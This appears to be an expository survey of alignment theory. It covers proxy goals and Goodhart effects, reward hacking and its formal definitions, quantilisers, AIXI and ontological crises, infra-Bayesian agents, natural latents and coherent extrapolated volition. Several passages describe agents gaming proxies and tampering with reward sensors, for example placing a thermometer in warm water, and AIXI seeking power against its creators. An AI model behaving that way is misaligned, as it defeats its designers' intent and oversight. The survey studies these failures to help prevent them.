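|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four are equally likely at the start, the formula above gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had the right values |
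|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Power therefore multiplies the effect of a single error. Cross and colleagues consider any finite world where values run from 0 to 1, people don't value all states equally, and they value no state at a perfect 1. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the check if the check allows disagreement on even one state. They construct the proxy by copying the human values and changing the worst state's value to 1.

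Ten two-way switches have 1,024 possible settings. An agent could value 1,023 of them (99.9%) correctly and still have a catastrophic goal. Testing 100 settings at random would miss the error about 90% of the time. Testing is even harder with twenty switches, which have more than a million settings.

The result is less severe if people consider some states perfect, provided their values take at least three different levels. If 50 of the 1,024 settings are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 51, because it has to undervalue all 50 as well as overvalue the worst. But a proxy that doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic can still be unsafe. If an agent gets only the crash wrong, valuing it at 1 like the perfect settings, and chooses with equal probability among the 51 settings it values most, it would still crash about 2% of the time.

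In a continuous world, no amount of this kind of testing is enough. Cross and colleagues let the state be a point in a bounded space, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms, and require value functions to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1. The check ensures that, for states drawn from any chosen probability density, f and g differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, a catastrophic proxy passes. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to f at the worst state and making some smaller adjustments. If the world is a line of length 1 and the researchers sample it evenly with β = 0.001, a spike narrower than 0.001 escapes the check, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

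### Goals that weigh things wrongly

Suppose instead that training succeeds in making the agent care about everything people care about. Cross and colleagues model human value as a function that rises with every attribute on a list, and require the agent's value function to rise with the same attributes. The two functions can differ only in their tradeoffs between attributes.

Such an agent won't waste resources, so it will head for the frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. When the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For example, a restaurant's agent might aim to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The outcome can be the worst possible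 one only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

How much an error in the weights matters depends on its size and the shape of the frontier. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an agent that counts happiness double achieves a total of 6.47 out of a possible 6.64. It would have to overweight happiness nineteenfold before it gave up beauty entirely, because each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. The example counts against the view that every small error is fatal, but where resources convert at a constant rate, a slight error in the weights can push everything to one extreme. An agent with roughly correct weights may do well if returns diminish, while one with a single badly wrong value may not.

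### Would training find a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They point out that their spike is not a natural function to learn, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned. To calculate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Training seems to produce simple functions more often, but simplicity again depends on the choice of programming language.

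However, some dangerous errors are easy to make. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward function that slightly rewards a means as well as the end it serves. In its main example, an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, which gives a large reward but is followed by a long wait before the agent can try again. Suppose the final reward is 100 and a full cycle takes about 100 steps, so pursuing the final goal yields about 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of the final reward, staying there yields 5 per step, and the agent never pursues the final goal. People often praise useful steps, so this error is much more plausible than a spike.

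*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that strong optimisation plausibly leads to severe failure by default, with the developer's utility falling as the proxy rises. Experiments support the more moderate conclusion that over-optimisation is common. Pan and colleagues (2022) built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and in five of them, optimising the imperfect reward led to worse behaviour as measured by the true reward. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved performance and then reduced it. These results concern particular tasks and don't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

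### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe to optimise no matter how training proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If it counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

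But that guarantee disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first scores 1 by the proxy and the second 0.5, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well by the proxy doesn't help. But if the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist.

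Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. One bad comparison makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would move from the better policy to the worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

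This suggests penalising a model for moving too far from its base model, a safeguard that chatbot developers already use. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the base model would almost never do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on the error in the reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model and being no more useful than it.

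For example, suppose the base model produces answers with a reward above t with probability 1/t², and the high rewards are all errors. One policy copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers that score above 10,000. Its average reward is at least 100, and its divergence from the base model is only about 0.13. A second policy copies the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives answers that score above a million. Its average reward is at least 1,000, but its divergence is only about 0.02. A penalty on divergence would therefore favour the second policy, although neither does anything more useful than the base model.

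If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, extreme errors are too rare to be worth the penalty, and under some further conditions loosening the penalty raises the true value. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but later models could still have heavy ones.

### Choosing from the top fraction

Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit optimisation directly, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantiliser ranks options from a base distribution by how well they meet its goal, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to each option's base probability.

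Suppose that one setting of the ten switches causes a crash, that the agent wrongly values this setting most, and that the base distribution is uniform over all 1,024 settings. A maximiser crashes every time. A quantiliser with q = 1/8 chooses at random among the 128 settings it ranks highest, so it crashes with probability 1/128, or about 0.8%. If the other 127 settings are worth 0.8 to people on average, the quantiliser's expected value is 0.79.

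A quantiliser discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution, which multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q. If the measure of harm is never negative, the expected harm from the quantiliser's choice is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from choosing from the base distribution. This guarantee holds for any such measure, so designers don't have to know which actions are dangerous.

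Quantilisers need a base distribution in which dangerous actions are rare. If 50 of the 1,024 settings were crashes and the agent overvalued all of them, the same quantiliser would crash 39% of the time. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1/128 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 independent choices is 54%. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find an excellent plan if such plans are rare, since a plan with a one-in-a-million chance in the base distribution has at most an eight-in-a-million chance after selection. Designers can reduce q to get better results, but that brings back the maximiser's risks. Quantilisers are therefore most useful for tasks that people already do safely and would like done somewhat better.

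### The cost of agreeing on values

Even if people could state their values precisely, they would still have to communicate them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how much communication this requires. N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs about M tasks. Each task has an objective that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state. The agents exchange messages until, for each task, their expected values for the objective are all within ε of one another with high probability.

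Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 6,600 bits for 10 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 1%. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it, so in this model the bound grows much more slowly with precision than with the number of objectives or agents.

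The formula alone doesn't establish Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable. 6,600 bits is less than a kilobyte, and language models train on far more text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every possible state needs its own. Nayebi's model also takes the objectives as given, so it measures how many bits are needed to reach agreement about them, not how hard it is to find the right ones.

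A stronger bound applies if each bit can change the agents' beliefs only gradually and they first establish common starting beliefs by a particular method. It is on the order of

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Ten switches already make D equal to 1,024, and each additional switch doubles it. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, using a number of messages that grows in proportion to D and more steeply with the numbers of tasks and agents.

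Agents with limited computing power do much worse. For two such agents and a single task, Nayebi calculates that one very demanding procedure could take far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. That number is an upper limit for that procedure and does not show that every method would be so slow. But Nayebi proves that methods based on sampling can need exponentially many samples when the agents disagree about a very rare state. Random checks have the same difficulty finding one bad setting among 1,024.

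Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives, such as those that make an agent accept correction, and testing the states where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of sampling all states evenly. In a talk on the same work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi adds that not every task needs close agreement, contrasting making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant.

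## How can a goal refer to the world when the agent's model of it is incomplete?

The railway and switch examples assign values to states that people and the agent describe the same way. An agent in the real world must build its own description from what it observes. That description will be incomplete and will change as the agent learns, so a goal stated in one description may have no clear meaning in the next.

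### AIXI and its reward channel

Much of the theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. In each cycle AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating what it receives. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, AIXI discards every program that contradicts its history so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and follows the policy π that maximises

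Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q), summed over the programs q that fit the history.

Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(π, q) is the total reward that the policy would collect up to some horizon if q were the environment.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter counts eight times as much. The shorter program predicts a total reward of 5 if AIXI opens a door and 4 if it doesn't. The longer one predicts 0 and 12. Opening the door scores 8 × 5 + 0 = 40, while leaving it shut scores 8 × 4 + 12 = 44, so AIXI leaves it shut. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) equivalently defines AIXI as the best policy for a single environment whose predictions are the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

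According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's weights, but another agent can still beat it in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that badly chosen weights can prevent AIXI from ever converging to the best actions.

AIXI's reward is part of its input, and its formula doesn't refer to whatever produces that input. Suppose people want a laboratory kept at 20°C, and AIXI gets a reward of 1 whenever a thermometer reads 20. Heating the laboratory and standing the thermometer in a cup of warm water then earn the same reward, and if the cup gives steadier readings, AIXI will prefer the cup. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) objects that people who build agents care about changes in the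 environment, and that any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put the goal into the agent's utility function than into an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories of actions and inputs. This gives designers many more goals to choose from, but a history still contains only the agent's actions and inputs, not states of the world such as the temperature of the laboratory.

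People also care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. An obvious way to give an agent such a goal is to score each history by the expected utility of the world, given that history:

U′(h) = E[U(world) | h].

This removes the agent's motive to use the cup, because an agent that remembers moving the thermometer no longer takes the reading as evidence about the room. But it requires beliefs that connect observations to the world that produces them, which AIXI's programs don't provide. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises further problems. U′ averages U over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about U′ may not give a similar guarantee about U in the actual world. Two agents with different sensors also have no common set of histories, so we couldn't say that their goals agree. And someone still has to define U over the contents of the world.

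### Ontological crises

De Blanc considers an agent whose designers taught it classical physics and told it to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Its new model may not contain atoms, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after the agent's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world.

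His proposed solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. The translation φ gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state t. The new utility is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over the old states t.

To find the translation φ, de Blanc also looks for one in the other direction, and chooses the pair with which each model best simulates the other. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, the result should be close to what the first model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

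He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of a simple search. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

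| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding old place | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation gives the intuitive answer for the right end, but the agent's sensors already identified that place. The second place is harder because the old goal might have meant "one step from the left end" or "a third of the way along", and the structure of the two models doesn't determine which. Half credit for the new middle place is therefore an artefact of the method. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it becomes impractical for large models.

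### What else AIXI leaves out

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and lists its gaps. The most obvious is that no computer can run it. Hutter describes a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each a time limit t, but its running time is on the order of t × 2^l. When l is 100, that is about 10³⁰ × t. Efficient learning algorithms exist for environments with few states, but those environments are too simple to represent the real world, and the algorithms assume that every mistake is reversible.

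Permanent mistakes are a separate problem, because regret bounds fail when they are possible. In Hutter's example, the agent's first action sends it to either heaven or hell forever. He argues that we shouldn't blame an agent too much for one wrong decision made without the necessary information, and suggests counting it as a single error instead of counting all the reward lost afterwards. This is a fair way to judge intelligence, but it doesn't make the agent any safer.

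Even without permanent mistakes, some simple environments take a very long time to learn. If a reward depends on typing a 20-bit password, the environment takes only about 20 bits more to describe than one with a known password, but an agent would need about half a million attempts on average to find the password. A satisfactory regret bound therefore can't depend on the environment's simplicity alone.

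A different problem arises when the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, imagines an agent that assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. But the actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the 8 tails, the agent gives tails a probability of 65%, and 16 heads follow. It then gives heads 67%, and 32 tails follow. More data never corrects the error, because none of the agent's hypotheses resembles the true pattern.

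A real-world agent's model is bound to be incomplete, because the world contains the agent itself and others like it. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation, since one well-chosen test can sometimes distinguish two hypotheses that are both too hard to compute. Another replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and an agent could learn would contain an exact description of the universe. The reply is persuasive about exact descriptions, but it doesn't address how good an approximation an agent needs.

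The remaining gap that bears on goals is what Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege, meaning that AIXI in effect assumes it has a special place in the universe. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how easily a program can generate AIXI's own inputs. Physicists, by contrast, call a theory simple when it has simple equations for particles or fields, even though the same theory would be very complicated as a description of the colours reaching one person's retina. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory described below. A proposed alignment protocol depends on this extension.

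### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole environment. An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability to each outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions (one that includes every mixture of its members). It doesn't specify which member is correct. The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

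Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it values each bet by its lowest possible expected payoff. A bet that pays 10 on heads has an expected payoff between 3 and 6, so the agent values it at 3 and prefers a sure 4. A Bayesian who considered every chance in that range equally likely would average them to 0.45, value the bet at 4.5 and choose it over the sure 4.

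This rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as a second bet that pays 10 on tails shows. If a separate, fair coin decides between the heads bet and the tails bet, the expected payoff is 5, whatever the original coin's chance of heads. If the fair coin decides between the sure 4 and the tails bet, the worst-case expected payoff is only 4. So the agent prefers the sure 4 to the heads bet, but reverses that preference when each is mixed equally with the tails bet. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from a different set of axioms in 1989, so an agent that gives up independence can still follow a simple theory of choice.

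Such an agent risks abandoning its own plans. Suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins 10 if it is yellow. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and bets on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black. Black and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls, so the agent's expected winnings are 6.7 whatever the proportion, whereas red and yellow might make up only one third. But if the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, it will switch to red, because there might be no black balls.

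The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of the possibilities an observation has ruled out. Each distribution becomes a pair (m, b), where m covers the cases still possible and b is the expected payoff from the others. If there are 10 black balls, there are 50 yellow ones, so b is 5.6, and a bet on black adds 1.1, which again gives 6.7. The total is the same for any number of black balls, so the agent keeps to its plan.

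Gelb uses a betting game to show how the worst-case rule helps against an opponent the agent can't model. Omega chooses one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions for the agent to bet on, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega knows the answers and can predict how the agent will bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet can't affect the answer, expects to gain 5 cents per bet and accepts. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever it can. Bob is wrong about at least one question three quarters of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every way Omega might choose the question in her credal set. Any bet then has a negative worst-case expected value, so she declines.

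AIXI's beliefs may be imprecise in this way. Some of its programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all, so its probabilities for the next input can add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider ignorance an equally natural interpretation. Under that interpretation, AIXI's beliefs form a credal set.

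*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward of 1 more often than the other. In a risky world, the option that gives the reward more often also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

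| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 609.6 | 65.0 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with accurate beliefs, and far better than one with badly wrong beliefs. In safe worlds, its regret was equivalent to picking the poorer option 99 times. Caution therefore adds a lot of regret when danger is rare, and how much it adds depends on which dangers the designer has the agent consider. If the designer includes every conceivable disaster, the agent will see no difference between its options, since all of them could end equally badly.

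### Regret bounds

Regret needs a new definition here, because no hypothesis describes the environment completely. A hypothesis counts as true if the environment always stays within the sets it allows, even if the environment varies from round to round or reacts to the agent. Regret over T rounds is then

R = T × V* − (expected total reward),

where V* is the best worst-case value that someone who knew the true hypothesis could secure in each round. In the coin example V* is 4, so an agent that always takes the sure 4 has no regret, even if the coin really lands heads 60% of the time and the bet would earn 6. This standard is less lenient than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If "heads exactly 60% of the time" is also among the agent's hypotheses, low regret requires it to earn about 6 per round.

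*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this setting and proved a regret bound for hypotheses of a roughly linear form. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much wider class of repeated decisions. One of its examples is a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of probability distributions. For tasks divided into episodes, with a limited number of states and actions, the paper reduced the growth of regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T, where T is the number of episodes. Its upper and lower bounds don't match, and its algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

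*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case, with regret that also grows as about √T. The learner keeps a record of the average outcomes it has seen and chooses the option with the best worst case within that record. If the new average fits the record, the reward is close to what the learner predicted. If it doesn't, the learner expands the record, which happens only about log T times. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a T^(2/3) bound, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

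The efficient algorithm requires the set of possible options and the set of possible outcomes to both be balls. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient solution. It is still unknown whether the episodic tasks studied by Appel and Kosoy have an efficient algorithm with √T regret.

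These results relax the assumption that the agent can describe its environment exactly, although some hypothesis in its class must still be true. They don't cover permanent mistakes, because V* is available in every round no matter what the agent did before. They also treat reward as a known function of the agent's action and observation, so an agent could satisfy the bounds while its thermometer sits in a cup of warm water.

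### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach the translation problem by asking which concepts any good model must contain. Two agents can make identical predictions and still explain them with different hidden variables, known as latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their theorem assumes two things:

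- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of that agent's latent.

Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a third condition:

- Redundancy: we can work out the value of Alice's latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

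A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about the other.

The proof starts from redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each carry the information in Alice's latent. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must carry that information too. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, as redundancy requires.

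The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. From the second batch alone, she could nearly always infer which side was more common in the first. Her average uncertainty would be 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is complete uncertainty. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

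If the quantum model of de Blanc's agent makes the same predictions about two parts of the gas as its old model, and explains all of the connection between the two parts, it must determine the temperature, whether or not it includes atoms. A goal about temperature could therefore survive a change of physics that a goal about atoms would not. The corridor is harder because the old and new models give different numbers of steps to cross it, so they don't meet the agreement condition.

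Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a fact that we can determine with certainty from either part, and the two parts must be independent once we know it. Two sisters' heights are correlated, but neither height reveals anything exact about the other, so they have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include temperature and the bias of a die, but it is unclear whether concepts such as kindness or fairness meet the conditions even approximately. Where a natural latent does exist, the theorem shows that a translation is possible but doesn't provide a way to find it. Someone would still have to locate the concept in the agent's model and make the goal refer to it.

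### Trusting a successor

An agent might replace itself as well as its concepts, and would then want its successor to serve the same goal. Suppose the agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. Suppose also that the successor acts only on what it can prove. The agent then needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes it difficult for an agent to prove that its successor is reliable when both reason in the same formal system S. If S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S also proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An agent can still prove that a successor with a weaker system is reliable, but each generation would then have to reason in a weaker system than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky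 and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and offered partial solutions, all with drawbacks.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made more progress by replacing proof with probability. Their logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a kind of prediction market, an idea Appel and Kosoy later adapted for their own algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future judgement. Roughly, the probability it now assigns to a statement, given that it will later assign that statement at least 90%, is already about 90% or higher. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only a successor's beliefs about mathematics, not whether the successor will keep the original goal.

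## Can a goal be defined as what people would want on reflection?

Designers could give an agent a procedure that picks out the right values and leave it to work out the result, instead of writing the values down or inferring them from behaviour. The agent needn't be able to run the procedure. It could act on its best guess about the result, just as someone who can't calculate the billionth digit of π can still bet sensibly on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a mathematically well-defined measure of how good an output is to be one of the ingredients of alignment, and would accept one that was slow and impractical to compute.

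### Coherent extrapolated volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, a term that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses for roughly what he would choose if he understood the situation. Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

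Knowing more is enough to settle the case of the boxes. The wish to be a better person matters when Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, even though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would extrapolate a Fred who had outgrown it, and would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people's values develop through contact with others, so predicting what Fred would think alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to his volition.

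Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence isn't a majority vote. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky made these rules optional while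 still writing the paper, because requiring so much agreement might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as an "initial dynamic", a replaceable procedure for working out what people would want to run instead. That might be a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. CEV starts from everyone alive, partly because programmers have no special claim to decide and partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the design. It would be simpler for an AI to fulfil each person's wishes separately, but Yudkowsky objects that separate individuals could never rewrite the rules governing how their wishes interact. They therefore couldn't switch to a collective procedure, whereas a collective procedure could later choose an individual one.

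### Does reflection have a single end point?

People who reflect carefully may not all arrive at the same place, and one person might arrive at different places depending on which arguments they heard first. Suppose someone gives animals' interests a weight x between 0 (none) and 1 (the same as people's), and each round of reflection changes it to

x′ = 3x² − 2x³.

Someone who starts at 0.45 reaches 0.34 after three rounds and eventually approaches 0, while someone who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.66 and eventually approaches 1. Both end points are stable, so neither person would see a reason to reconsider. The rule is invented, but it shows that more than one answer can be stable under reflection, and that the answer also depends on how many rounds someone completes.

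Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent results. The procedure could check whether one result stands out as best. If several are acceptable, he doesn't mind which one it reaches, provided people would find the resulting world a good place to live. He also wants the AI to leave options open where people's views diverge, and to shut down safely if their volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate. This is a reasonable answer to disagreement between good outcomes, but a much weaker one if some of the self-consistent results are terrible, because people couldn't then detect the error from the procedure's own result.

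Yudkowsky considers having a person, the "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. But he points out that many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have been horrified by interracial marriage in 2000. A judge therefore couldn't tell from their own horror whether the outcome was a moral catastrophe or moral progress.

### Combining many people's values

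People may also still disagree after reflection, and then the procedure has to combine what they want. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into a complete, transitive group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Peter Eckersley used similar impossibility results to argue against giving AI systems a single strict objective.

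Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to CEV, because CEV uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But CEV needs a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and utility functions don't provide one. The table gives two people's utilities for three plans. If they don't reach an agreement, each gets a utility of 0.

| Plan | First person | Second person | Sum | Product |
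|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Adding the utilities favours A. Multiplying the second person's utilities by 10 changes none of that person's choices, but the sums become 22, 57 and 81, which favours C. Nash bargaining maximises the product of what each person gains over having no agreement, and it selects B on either scale. However, its choice depends on what each person would get without an agreement. If the first person could get 6 without one, Nash bargaining would select a roughly even gamble between A and B, which gives that person more than B does. Designers can avoid Arrow's result, but only by deciding how to compare people's gains or how much their existing advantages should count.

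Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even one person's values can all be put on one scale, before anyone combines them with other people's.

### QACI: asking what someone would have answered

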